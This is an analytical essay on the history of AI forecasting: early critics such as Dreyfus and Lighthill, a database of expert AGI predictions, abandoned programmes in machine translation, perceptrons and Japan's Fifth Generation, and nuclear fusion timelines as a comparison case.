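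### What the critics got right

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most substantial early case against AI in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 RAND Corporation report that he expanded into the book *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972. He found that in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition alike, researchers quickly succeeded with simple tasks, announced that they had taken a first step towards intelligence, and then made much slower progress.

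Dreyfus argued that the early successes had never justified the announcements. By the same reasoning, he said, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the Moon. Explicit rules may work on a simple task because someone has already removed everything irrelevant from it. In ordinary life, people have to notice what matters in a situation, and Dreyfus thought they do this without following rules. Success on simple tasks was likely whether or not the methods would work on harder ones, so it was only weak evidence that they would.

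Many AI researchers dismissed Dreyfus, and Muehlhauser expected to agree with them. After reading Dreyfus's 1965 report, he decided that its criticisms of the methods of the time were largely correct and made for roughly the right reasons. He also found that the few researchers who replied had often misrepresented it. He admits that he could not read the report as someone in 1965 would have, because he knew what happened next.

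The critique's broadest claim has failed. Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a digital computer programmed with the symbolic rules of the 1960s. Neural networks run on digital computers, and they now do much of what he said required human intuition, including translation and pattern recognition. His argument about first steps is still sound, and it applies to any new method that has succeeded only on simplified tasks. It has less force against systems that succeed on many kinds of difficult work.

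There is also a selection effect in which critics we remember. If we judged early scepticism by Dreyfus alone, we would think it better reasoned than it was. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube published a book arguing that Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems in mathematics, ruled out machine intelligence. Muehlhauser found this unconvincing, because Taube never explained why the theorem would not rule out intelligence in brains too. Like Dreyfus, Taube was right that AI was not about to arrive, but few people remember him.

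The mathematician James Lighthill reached a conclusion similar to Dreyfus's, but for different reasons. His 1973 report for Britain's Science Research Council led the government to end its support for AI at all but two universities. Lighthill blamed the field's disappointments largely on the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider as a problem gets bigger.

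If a program has ten options at every step, there are 10^*n* possible sequences of *n* steps, so a six-step problem has a million and a twelve-step problem has a trillion. A computer a thousand times as fast can search only three steps further in the same time, and the 2.9 million-fold gain from the IBM 704 to the phone adds fewer than seven. This explains why a program could do well on a demonstration problem but fail on a real one, and why faster computers would not be enough to solve the real one.

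The arithmetic is as true now as it was in 1973, but it assumes that the program considers every option. If a program learned to ignore all but the best two options at each step, a twelve-step problem would have 4,096 sequences instead of a trillion. AlphaGo learned which moves were worth considering in much this way. People face the same combinatorial explosion and still manage to plan, so it could never have shown that general intelligence was out of reach. Lighthill had found a good reason to expect little from the search methods of his day, but it does not apply to methods that learn where to search, so the early failures are poor evidence about those methods.

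### Ninety-five predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of predictions to try to show how experts in general have forecast AI, which famous quotations cannot do. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled the database from the literature on behalf of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the future of AI and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They found 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

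Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance. He left the date unchanged if the forecaster predicted only a partial AI or a superintelligent one. For phrases such as "during this century", he had to judge whether the forecaster meant a range or a deadline. He and Sotala then separated the 62 predictions by people with relevant expertise from the 33 by journalists, writers and other non-experts.

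The experts disagreed widely, and their dates often differed by fifty years. They most often predicted that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, as 21 of their 62 predictions did (34%). Among non-experts, 13 of 33 predictions fell in that range (39%). The joke that AI is always twenty years away therefore has some basis, but most predictions in both groups fell outside that range. The data did not support another popular theory, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which the researchers could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of it.

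Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts are no better than non-experts at predicting when AI will arrive. They had expected this, because studies of expertise find that people develop good judgement when they repeat a task and soon learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts when AI will arrive may wait decades to find out. If AI also depends on new insights, the prediction is even harder, and they compared it to guessing when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis.

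That reasoning is persuasive, but the comparison of experts with non-experts is weaker evidence for it. As Armstrong and Sotala acknowledge, two groups can predict the same average wait for AI even if one is more accurate. Journalists may also have taken their dates from the experts they interviewed, in which case the two groups would match however accurate the experts were.

Armstrong and Sotala also compared the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed with the rest. The two groups looked much alike, which they took as a sign that newer predictions probably suffered from the same errors. AI Impacts showed that this inference does not work. Suppose that in 1985, 1995 and 2005 equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By 2012 the ten-year predictions from 1985 and 1995 would have failed, along with the twenty-year predictions from 1985, but none of the thirty-year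 predictions would have. The failed predictions would have shorter timelines on average than the full set, even though people's habits had never changed. If the failures in a real database look just like the full set, that suggests that older and newer predictions differ.

AI Impacts compared old and new predictions directly, using a later version of the database, and found that those from before and after 2000 covered similar ranges of years ahead. But all six predictions from before 1980 were shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen only once in 64 times if each had an even chance of falling below it. Michie, however, surveyed about ten times as many people, and their median was 50 years, longer than in most surveys since 2005. The early optimism in the database is probably due largely to who published predictions.

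When AI forecasts stay the same distance ahead for decades, AI Impacts counts that as some evidence against them, but notes that a reasonable forecast can behave in the same way. Someone who gave AI a fixed 1 in 30 chance of arriving each year would keep putting the even-odds date about twenty years ahead until it arrived. It would be a mistake, though, to ignore what the years without AI show about whether 1 in 30 was too high.

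### What such a sample can support

The database is less varied than its size suggests. Muehlhauser classified 65 forecasts in the later version that were made by individuals. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Together these make up 46 of the 65, or about 70%. Only three of the 65 date from 1971 to 1992, and all three extrapolated trends in computing power.

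The people who collected the forecasts worked with MIRI, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the 1990s futurists, had co-founded. Most of Kruel's interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website MIRI had created. Muehlhauser suspects that people with contacts among machine-learning researchers would have found a rather different set of forecasts.

Forecasters who read and argue with one another also provide less information than the same number who work independently. If the opinions of *n* people have an average correlation of *r*, their mean is as informative as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent people. Nobody has measured the correlation among the 18 futurists, but if it were 0.5, their mean would be as informative as that of about two independent forecasters.

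The failed predictions in the database also all erred by being too early, because no prediction can prove too late until AGI exists. Every prediction that has come due has failed, and this would be true even if AGI were going to arrive next month. Likewise, every dated prediction of a computer chess champion that came due before 1997 failed.

Such a sample can still show that individual experts deserve little trust when they name a year. If competent people disagree by fifty years, most of them must be far from the right date, whatever it is and however the sample was chosen. The sample can also show that particular people, such as Simon, were overconfident, but not what proportion of AI researchers were too optimistic or by how many years to correct a forecast made today. Michie's survey is better evidence of the whole field's views in the early 1970s than all the famous quotations together,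 because it also included people who would never have published a date.

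## Three programmes closed as failures whose goals were later reached

At least three AI programmes ended in public failure decades before other researchers reached their goals: American machine translation, early neural networks and Japan's Fifth Generation project. A programme's closure therefore does not show that its goal is out of reach. It looks like better evidence about the goal than a missed date, which counts against the forecaster, because people have tried to reach the goal, spent the money and given up.

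Like the stories about Rutherford, Fermi and Wright, these three programmes are famous partly because of how they turned out, so they cannot show how often closed programmes had reachable goals. They are more useful for checking what a careful observer should have concluded from the evidence available when each programme closed.

### Machine translation

On 7 January 1954 an IBM computer in New York translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. In IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), the Georgetown University linguist Leon Dostert said that electronic translation might well be achieved in important areas of several languages in "five, perhaps three years". Plumb (1954) reported in the New York Times that IBM would design a special translating machine, to be ready within three to five years.

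The program used 250 Russian words and six rules. One rule reversed the order of certain pairs of words, so that *gyeneral mayor* became "major general". Dostert guessed that translating scientific and technical writing in general might take as many as a hundred rules.

The US government paid for most of the work that followed. By 1965 its agencies had spent $19.8 million, or very roughly $200 million at today's prices. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, estimates that about $12 to 13 million of this went to American translation research, because the total includes computer equipment and some unrelated linguistics.

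In 1964 the agencies funding machine translation set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to assess what their money had produced. John Pierce, a sceptic from Bell Labs, chaired it. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that nobody had yet achieved machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, and that "none is in immediate prospect".

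The committee had good evidence for this. After eight years of work, the Georgetown project still needed people to correct its output. One system mistranslated "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets". In a test on physics papers, readers of uncorrected machine translations were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

ALPAC also found that the government had little need for machine translation. The government's main translation service had 4,000 translators under contract but used only about 300 of them in an average month. It charged $16 per thousand English words, while the Air Force's machine translations, including human correction, cost about $36 per thousand Russian words. The case for closing the programme therefore rested on price as well as difficulty. If translators had been scarce and expensive, the same technical results might have justified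 another decade of funding, and the committee admitted that a pressing need might have changed its attitude.

According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial US funding for about twenty years and convinced the public that machine translation was hopeless. The funding ended less suddenly than people often say. Georgetown had received no money since 1963, and a project at the University of Texas continued until 1975. But Nelson (1967) wrote that "the bloom is now off the rose", and found only a small number of American institutions still working on machine translation.

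Researchers at IBM revived the field with a different method. Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990), in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, gave up writing rules and estimated probabilities from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. To translate a French sentence *T*, their program looked for the English sentence *S* with the highest value of

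P(*S*) × P(*T* | *S*).

The first term is the probability of *S* as a piece of English, and the second is the probability that a translator would turn *S* into *T*. The program learned these probabilities by counting and re-estimating, with no grammar or dictionary. It rated *bravo* the most likely French translation of "hear", for instance, because English-speaking members shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking members shout "Bravo!"

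The published introduction to *Twenty Years of Bitext* (2013), a talk by Brown and Mercer of the IBM team, traces Google Translate and Microsoft Translator back to this work. Google launched its service in 2006, forty years after ALPAC, and millions of people were soon reading unedited machine translations. Neural networks replaced the statistical method about ten years later.

ALPAC had also described a more ambitious goal, output that nobody could distinguish from an American scientist's writing. Machines now seem to have reached that standard for many kinds of text. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), professionals judged human and machine translations in 15 language pairs, and the human translations finished in the top group in only six. However, none of the pairs involved translation into English, and the best systems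 still had trouble with specialised terms and non-standard writing. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report by the developers of a newer system, describes an older test covering 55 languages and dialects as mostly "solved".

Human editing of machine translations has also become more useful. When ALPAC tried it, editing took as long as translating from scratch. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), an automatic scoring system ranked post-edited translations first and translations people had written from scratch in the middle. Human judges might rank them differently, since an automatic score can favour polished text.

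A careful observer in 1966 should have discarded Dostert's predicted dates and lost most of their confidence in hand-written rules. Hutchins objects that ALPAC compared the tidy output of 1954 with that of later systems, some of them experimental, that had to handle unprepared text. The later systems did have a harder job, and for that reason the comparison showed that success on chosen sentences had revealed little about how systems would perform on ordinary ones.

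The committee never said that machine translation was hopeless, and the observer would have been wrong to conclude that it was. Pierce recommended spending $2.5 to 3 million a year on computational linguistics, more than the government had spent on machine translation in an average year. Victor Yngve, who led MIT's translation project, told the committee that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible, but that it needed basic knowledge nobody had, and it was "anybody's guess" when that would come.

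### What *Perceptrons* proved

The promises made for neural networks were even bolder. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt and the US Navy presented the perceptron, a machine that learned from examples. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected it to eventually walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. The Office of Naval Research paid for much of the work. By 1960 Rosenblatt's group had built a perceptron that used 400 light sensors and learned to tell simple shapes and letters apart.

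A basic perceptron multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results, and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. When the output is wrong, a learning rule adjusts the weights. If some set of weights gives the right output for every example, the rule will find such a set.

For some simple problems, no such weights exist. Suppose a perceptron has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer yes when exactly one of them is 1. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. The machine must answer no when both inputs are 0, so *t* cannot be negative. It must answer yes when either input alone is 1, so *a* and *b* must each exceed *t*. Their sum then exceeds 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the machine will also wrongly answer yes when both inputs are 1, and no amount of training can correct this.

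Minsky and Papert proved much more general results in *Perceptrons* (1969). They gave the machine a layer of fixed detectors, each of which could compute any function of its own part of a picture. Only the weights on the detectors' outputs could change. They then asked how large those parts would need to be.

A perceptron can tell whether a picture contains an odd number of black points only if at least one of its detectors looks at every point. It can tell whether a shape is all in one piece only if its detectors look at more and more points at once as the picture grows, without limit. A perceptron whose detectors see only small parts of a large picture therefore cannot solve either problem. These limits are mathematically proven, and faster computers do not remove them.

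But the proofs apply only to networks with one layer of adjustable weights. A second layer solves the two-input problem. One unit detects whether at least one input is 1, another detects whether both are, and a third turns on if the first is on and the second is off. People already knew that networks with several layers could represent such functions, but they lacked a good way to train them. Minsky and Papert discussed these networks only briefly. Their "intuitive judgment" was that extending their subject to many layers would be sterile, and they called it an important research problem to find out whether that was true.

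Many people treated this guess as part of the proof. Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) describes a controversy that was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened in the late 1980s. In a later article, Olazaran argues that the official history, in which neural networks had to be abandoned, became established because the rival symbolic approach was gaining institutions, money and authority. Researchers rewrote that history when neural networks revived.

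Olazaran also argues that in scientific disputes one side's technical superiority is a result of its victory and cannot explain it. That is too strong here, because the theorems would have been true whoever won. But his account helps explain how people came to treat a theorem about one layer as a judgment on a whole field. Once funding and students go elsewhere, few people are left to point out how narrow the original result was.

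The missing training method was backpropagation, which works backwards from a network's error to calculate how each weight should change. Paul Werbos proposed using it for neural networks in his 1974 doctoral thesis, only five years after *Perceptrons*, but it did not become widely known until 1986. The revival that followed produced some useful systems, such as readers of handwritten digits, but neural networks came to dominate AI only after 2012, when a large one easily won a major image-recognition contest. Descendants of Rosenblatt's machine now see, talk and write, and control robots that walk. People disagree about whether any could be conscious.

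In 1969 it was reasonable to conclude that single-layer perceptrons would never fulfil the Navy's hopes. It was also reasonable to be somewhat pessimistic about deeper networks, since people had spent about ten years looking for a way to train them. The error was to conclude that deeper networks could not work because nobody knew how to train them. A single new algorithm later made it possible to train them.

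### The Fifth Generation and expert systems

Japan announced its Fifth Generation project in 1981 as a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The planners wanted people to be able to talk to these machines, show them pictures and ask them questions. They also wanted automatic translation with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy. The machines were to reason by formal logic on many processors at once, performing 100 million to a billion logical steps a second.

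The project ran from 1982 to 1992 and cost about $400 million. Its engineers built parallel computers with hundreds of processors and roughly reached the lower end of their speed target. But the machines could not hold a conversation or interpret ordinary pictures, and there was little demand for them. Ordinary computers were improving so quickly that special hardware for logic soon lost its advantage. The government ended the main project on schedule and gave the software away.

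Other countries had responded to the announcement with programmes of their own. According to a standard textbook quoted by Muehlhauser, American companies formed a research consortium, and Britain restored the AI funding it had cut after the Lighthill report. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, mostly through expert systems.

An expert system called R1 helped the computer manufacturer DEC configure customers' orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The chemical company DuPont had a hundred expert systems in use and was saving about $10 million a year. Other systems were costly to maintain because people had to write and update their rules by hand, and they often failed on cases the rules did not cover. The boom in expert systems collapsed in the late 1980s.

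This boom was about specialised products, so it should not be counted as a second failed attempt at AGI. DEC wanted correct orders, and it got them. Even the excited press coverage was mostly about such products. Muehlhauser found a 1982 Fortune article that opened by comparing "genuine intelligence" in a computer to the Industrial Revolution, but was mostly about how hard it was to make even simple, narrow programs work. Two years later the article's writer reported that Minsky and another AI researcher, Roger Schank, thought expert systems relied largely on twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical, and that real advances in machine intelligence would need new breakthroughs.

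The Fifth Generation project was more ambitious than the expert-systems companies of the 1980s. It should count as a failed attempt at several important parts of AGI, because its goals included conversation, translation and understanding pictures. But its plan did not require a machine that could do virtually all cognitive tasks as well as a person. A pessimist's list of failed attempts at AGI that includes every one of the expert-systems companies is mostly made up of businesses that were not trying to build AGI.

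By about 2023, large language models could do most of what the Japanese planners had wanted from their machines. The models ran on massively parallel hardware, as the planners had expected, but they learned from enormous amounts of text and images instead of using the hand-written logical rules the planners had intended.

An observer in 1992 had good reason to doubt that faster logic machines would lead to general intelligence. The engineers had achieved much of the speed they wanted, but not the abilities it was meant to produce. But this did not justify concluding that conversational computers were impossible. Very few people had tried to train a large neural network on text, so there was almost no evidence about whether that would work.

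### A failed method and a difficult goal

In all three cases people confused the failure of a method with the difficulty of a goal. A simple model shows how the two are related. Let *p* be the probability that the current method reaches the goal by some date, and *q* the probability that some other method does. If the two are independent,

P(goal reached) = 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

Suppose that in 1960 someone gave hand-written rules a 40% chance of producing useful machine translation by 2010, and all other methods together a 25% chance. The overall probability of success was then 55%. If the rules later prove hopeless, *p* falls to zero and the overall probability falls to 25%. That is a large drop, but the failure cannot lower the probability further unless it is also evidence against the other methods.

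The failure of one method is often evidence against others. Yngve believed that a machine would have to understand a text to translate it properly, and Claude Shannon wrote in 1963 that first-rate translation would require at least some primitive notion of meaning. If meaning was the obstacle, it would hinder every method, so the failure of rules was also a reason to lower *q*. How far to lower it depended on how much the other methods had in common with the one that failed. The IBM researchers' statistical method had very little in common with hand-written rules. They called their models of language "linguistically simpleminded", but made more progress than many people who had studied grammar in detail.

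Neural networks are a harder case for this model, because the abandoned method was an early form of the one that eventually worked. In 1969 it was right to set *p* to zero for single-layer perceptrons, but wrong to do so for all neural networks. Before writing off a method, we need to ask how broadly to define it and whether anyone has tested it properly.

The pessimists were nevertheless right about timing. Useful machine translation arrived about forty years after the ALPAC report. Neural networks won their most famous contest 43 years after *Perceptrons*, and computers took about thirty years after the Fifth Generation project ended to do what its planners had promised. Someone who said "not for at least 25 years" on each closing date would have been right all three times. The closures may have caused part of the delay, since researchers who cannot get funding make slower progress. The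 three cases are therefore good evidence against calling a goal hopeless when a programme fails, but poor evidence that the goal is close.

### Were the computers simply too weak?

A common explanation for the early failures is that researchers had too little computing power and data. The mathematician Warren Weaver suggested a statistical approach to translation in 1949, but researchers soon abandoned it, citing theoretical objections. Brown and colleagues argued in 1990 that the true obstacles had been weak computers and a lack of machine-readable text. By then, computers were about 100,000 times as fast as in 1950. Sharman (1990) similarly put the growth in both computing power and storage at five or six orders of magnitude.

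The shortage was even greater for neural networks. The network that won the image contest in 2012 had 60 million weights and learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs, going through the set about 90 times. Each pass took roughly 4 to 5 billion arithmetic operations per photograph, so the training took about 5 × 10^17 operations in total. The table roughly estimates how long this would have taken on earlier machines.

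| Computer | Year | Operations per second (approximate) | Time to train the 2012 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 704 | 1954 | 12 thousand | 1.3 million years |
| CDC 7600, the fastest computer of its day | 1969 | 10 million | 1,600 years |
| Cray-2 supercomputer | 1985 | 2 billion | 8 years |
| Two graphics cards | 2012 | 1 trillion | 6 days |

The first two machines could not even have stored the network. Special hardware would not have easily solved the problem. One reader of *The Perceptron Controversy*, a LessWrong post, points out in the comments that early computers saved money by reusing one small arithmetic unit. A neural network built directly in hardware needs huge numbers of connections working in parallel, which would probably have taken an unaffordable amount of silicon.

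Data was less of an obstacle for translation than Brown and colleagues suggest. In the 1964 fiscal year, the US government spent $1.3 million at its main translation service, which at $16 per thousand words paid for about 80 million words of English. The translations came from many languages and existed only on paper, but typing cost about $1.50 per thousand words. The IBM group's first experiment used about 800,000 words in each language, which typists in 1964 could have copied for about $2,400. It also had to estimate 81 million parameters, while the computer in the 1954 demonstration could store only about a million short words. The government could easily have afforded the text, but it had no computer that could learn much from it.

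The obvious objection is that people found this explanation only once they knew which method had worked. Anyone can defend a failed programme by saying it needed more computing power. If that excuse is available for every failure, no failure can count as evidence that a goal is difficult.

Some researchers did mention weak computers at the time. Yngve expected rapid advances in computing to make automatic translation economical if it was possible at all. Shannon noted in 1963 that simulated neural networks had a few thousand neurons at best, against the ten billion he believed were in the human brain. He correctly predicted that they would produce no spectacular results within "the next decade or two".

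However, neither man thought computing power was the main problem. Yngve stressed the lack of basic knowledge about language. Shannon said in 1961 that if someone solved the theoretical problem of designing a more brain-like computer within a few years, the hardware to build it would probably be available. He was much too optimistic about hardware. So people gave parts of this explanation at the time, but its most important claim, that computing power mattered more than theory, comes mainly from hindsight.

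A better answer to the objection is that the explanation does not excuse every failure. If a method failed only because computers were too weak, it should start to work when they become faster. Neural networks passed this test. The design that won in 2012 was similar to networks from the late 1980s, with some useful improvements, but it was far larger and had far more data. Rule-based translation had decades of faster computers and still lost to statistical methods. The Fifth Generation engineers got much of the speed they had asked for, but logic programming did not produce the abilities they had promised. Single-layer perceptrons also fail the test, because Minsky and Papert's theorems hold however fast the computer is.

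The test works only once more powerful computers exist, so it would not have helped anyone in 1969. Anyone who blames the first fifty years without AGI on weak computers should therefore say in advance how much computing power they think would be enough. Failures with well over that amount could then count as evidence that AGI is difficult.

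## Nuclear fusion and the promise that stays decades away

Fusion researchers have had a defined target since 1955, when the British engineer John Lawson calculated the conditions that a useful reactor would have to meet. Physicists have measured their distance from those conditions ever since, but no forecast of when fusion power would arrive has yet come true. According to an old joke, fusion is thirty years away and always will be, and people who doubt forecasts of AGI often say the same about AI.

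Fusion is famous partly because it is unfinished, so it cannot show how long ambitious research usually takes. But its promises, budgets and results are unusually well documented, so we can see why the dates slipped.

### From hot fuel to a power station

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. Most designs use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei repel each other, so the fuel must be hot enough for them to collide hard, dense enough for them to collide often, and confined long enough for the reactions to repay the energy spent on heating. Physicists combine these requirements in one number:

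triple product = density × temperature × confinement time.

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that holds the fuel in a magnetic field. To release as much fusion energy as its heating puts in, it needs a triple product (density times temperature times confinement time) of about 10^21 keV·s/m³, assuming a temperature of around 20 keV (one keV is about 12 million degrees). Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, point out that longer confinement can make up for lower density, but nothing can make up for a low temperature. One experiment in 2018 reached 10^21 at only 2.6 keV and was still well short of breaking even.

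There are several ways to define breaking even. In August 2021 the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a $3.5 billion laser laboratory in California, released 1.3 megajoules from a tiny capsule of fuel. According to Physics Today's *Lawrence Livermore claims a milestone in laser fusion*, this was about five times the energy the capsule absorbed. But it was only about 70% of the energy in the laser beams, the usual basis for calculating scientific gain.

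NIF's best shot, in April 2025, had a scientific gain of 4.13, but the lasers draw about 300 megajoules of electricity per shot, roughly 35 times the energy that shot released. A power station needs net plant energy, which means it must generate more electricity than the whole site uses. No experiment had achieved this by September 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear fusion’s moment of truth* (2026). Commercial power is harder still, because the plant must also run reliably for years and sell electricity at a price customers will pay.

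### Seventy years of dates

In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha opened a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva with a forecast that within two decades "a method will be found for liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner", as quoted by Gateway House, an Indian think tank. TIME's *The Atomic Future* reported this as a prediction of useful electric power by 1975, and added that Bhabha thought he was being conservative. In the quoted words he predicted only a method for controlling fusion, although he went on to say that the world's energy problems would then be solved forever. When someone asked him at the next Geneva conference, in 1958, how long it would take now, he answered twenty years minus two, according to Modern Power Systems.

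Other experts were less hopeful, but their predictions were still too early. In 1968 the physicist David Rose said full-scale development could begin within five years and fusion might reach the power grid 20 to 30 years after that, according to Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy*. That implied a date between about 1993 and 2003. In *Fusion power’s future*, Turchi (2022) remembers the predicted wait for a reactor growing as the research programmes aged, from 10 years when they were 10 years old to 20 years when they were 20, and so on. This is one physicist's memory of many briefings.

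In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (2023), Takeda, Keeley and Managi collected 45 texts from 1985 to 2022 that mention how far away fusion was. They fitted a curve to the statements about when a first plant would supply the grid. The third column of the table adds each wait to its corresponding year.

| Year | Years until a first plant, on the fitted curve | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 19.3 | 2012 |
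| 2003 | 28.3 | 2031 |
| 2013 | 27.8 | 2041 |
| 2023 | 17.8 | 2041 |

On these figures, the expected date slipped by almost thirty years over two decades and then stayed the same. Takeda and colleagues conclude that the joke about fusion always being decades away is technically wrong.

The data are too weak to support much confidence in that, and they reflect the field's mood more than its considered forecasts. At least a dozen entries are versions of the joke, which the researchers counted as forecasts on the assumption that people who repeat it share the sentiment. One entry, counted as a forecast of 50 years, comes from a book that set out to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away. Takeda and colleagues also report that the expected wait has shortened by 2.5 years per decade for a first plant and 4.3 years per decade for a commercial one, but neither linear trend is statistically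 significant.

### A plan with five dates

In July 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) published the most careful forecast from the early decades, *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan*. It set out five levels of funding, called "Logics", and gave a possible operating date for a demonstration reactor under each.

| Logic | Funding | Demonstration reactor | Cost from 1978 (billions of 1978 dollars) |
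|---|---|---|---|
| I | Research at an arbitrary level | Perhaps never | Not given |
| II | Moderate growth | Early 21st century | 16.2 |
| III | Aggressive | 1998 | 15.5 |
| IV | Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | 14.8 |
| V | Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | 20.1 |

Logic II, the slower programme, would have cost more in total than Logic III because it would have had to fund its laboratories for longer. Only Logic V, the crash programme, would have cost much more.

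US fusion funding fell short of both Logic III and Logic II. Between 1978 and 1990, Logic III would have required about $8.9 billion, or roughly $18 billion in 1990 dollars, and Logic II about $11.5 billion in 1990 dollars. By the end of the 1990 fiscal year, the United States had spent only about $11 billion in 1990 dollars since its fusion research began in the 1950s. That leaves Logic I, under which ERDA warned that a practical system "might never be built".

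The 1998 date depended on funding that never came, so critics are wrong to cite it as a missed deadline. But the plan was not vindicated either, because nobody found out whether the money would have been enough.

There are reasons to doubt that it would have been. Logic III also assumed adequate technical progress, and the planners had a lot to learn. They expected the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) to start in 1981 and to be the first tokamak to burn deuterium and tritium. It started in late 1982 and did not burn tritium until 1993, two years after a European machine. In 1982 physicists also discovered that plasma, the hot fuel, suddenly retains heat much better once it gets enough heating power, which the 1976 planners could not have allowed for. *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026) describes the first model that reliably predicts how much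 power this change requires.

Someone who wants to know when fusion will arrive also has to forecast whether anyone will pay for it. Suppose that in 1976 a forecaster gave Logic III a 30% chance of being funded, and a reactor by 1998 a 50% chance with that funding and a 5% chance without it. The overall chance was

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 18.5%.

If the money does not come and neither does the reactor, the forecaster has learned almost nothing about whether the 50% was right.

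Between 1976 and 1990, the estimated cost of reaching a demonstration reactor fell even though the estimated time grew. In 1976, Logic III estimated that it would take 22 years and about $31 billion in 1990 dollars. In 1990, American planners estimated 30 years and $18 billion, although part of the saving came from relying more on other countries. The new date, 2020, was again conditional, this time on a budget of about $600 million a year by the mid-1990s, but Congress cut the budget.

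### What the machines achieved

The table shows how the triple product rose while the promised dates were passing, using Wurzel and Hsu's compilation.

| Tokamak | Year | Triple product (keV·s/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| T-3 | 1969 | 2.0 × 10^16 |
| PLT | 1976 | 3.2 × 10^18 |
| Alcator C | 1984 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| TFTR | 1995 | 7.9 × 10^20 |
| JET | 2021 | 2.2 × 10^20 |
| ITER (projected) | 2039 | 7.4 × 10^21 |

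Between 1969 and 1995 the record rose about 40,000-fold, doubling every 1.7 years. The number of transistors on a chip grew at the same rate, and fusion enthusiasts have often made the comparison. The writer Brian Potter rejects it as misleading, according to Hackaday's *Can We Ever Achieve Fusion Power?* (2024). The comparison fails after 1995, because no tokamak has beaten TFTR's record since. Anyone who extended the trend in 1995 would have expected ITER's performance by about 2001.

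JET, the European tokamak, set the tokamak record for scientific gain in 1997, at 0.63. The record has not risen since, mainly because the next step required a much larger and more expensive machine, and nobody has yet finished a tokamak designed to do better. JET's later experiments with tritium, in 2021 and 2023, were meant to prepare for ITER, not to set records. It would therefore be wrong to count the 29 years since 1997 as 29 failed attempts, but also wrong to ignore them, since a goal is harder if each serious attempt costs billions.

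NIF could try much more often, and it kept improving. Its gain was 0.01 in 2013, 0.09 in February 2021 and 0.69 that August. In December 2022, ten years after the laboratory had hoped to reach a gain above 1, NIF released 3.1 megajoules from about 2 megajoules of laser light, a gain of 1.5. This was the first controlled experiment with a gain above 1, and NIF had achieved eight by April 2025. It set a record of 8.6 megajoules that month, which still stood in March 2026, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs NIF. NIF's director reported that damage to the optics had by then forced a temporary limit on the laser's energy (Brunton, 2026, in *National Ignition Facility Update*).

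The laser programme also shows how completion dates can slip despite steady progress. In the 1960s the physicist John Nuckolls estimated that laser fusion would take about 1,000 joules. The laboratory's current director, Kim Budil, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026) that it took two million. Over sixty years the lasers became vastly more powerful, but the estimate of the energy they had to deliver also grew. Suppose a team promises to finish a job in twenty years because it thinks the job needs 100 units of work and it can do five a year. If after ten years it has done 50 units, as planned, but has learned that the job needs 150, it still has twenty years of work left.

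A high triple product is also only part of that job. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, call it one of many equally important factors. The 1976 plan listed 21 requirements for a demonstration reactor, and only four were physics. The rest included materials, maintenance and tritium handling. In Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always 10 Years Away?*, a co-founder of a fusion engineering company worries that the public now expects fusion before the industrial foundations are ready.

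### Fusion at the end of 2026

ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, has become the symbol of fusion's delays. As recently as 2020, its schedule allowed for a burning plasma in 2035, but full operation with tritium is now planned for 2039. Feore (2026) reports in *Brussels bets on fusion power* that the estimated cost of Europe's share alone has risen by €4.2 billion to €25.8 billion. Assembly has recently gone well. According to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026), engineers had installed six of the nine sections of the reactor's core by July 2026, the sixth almost six months early.

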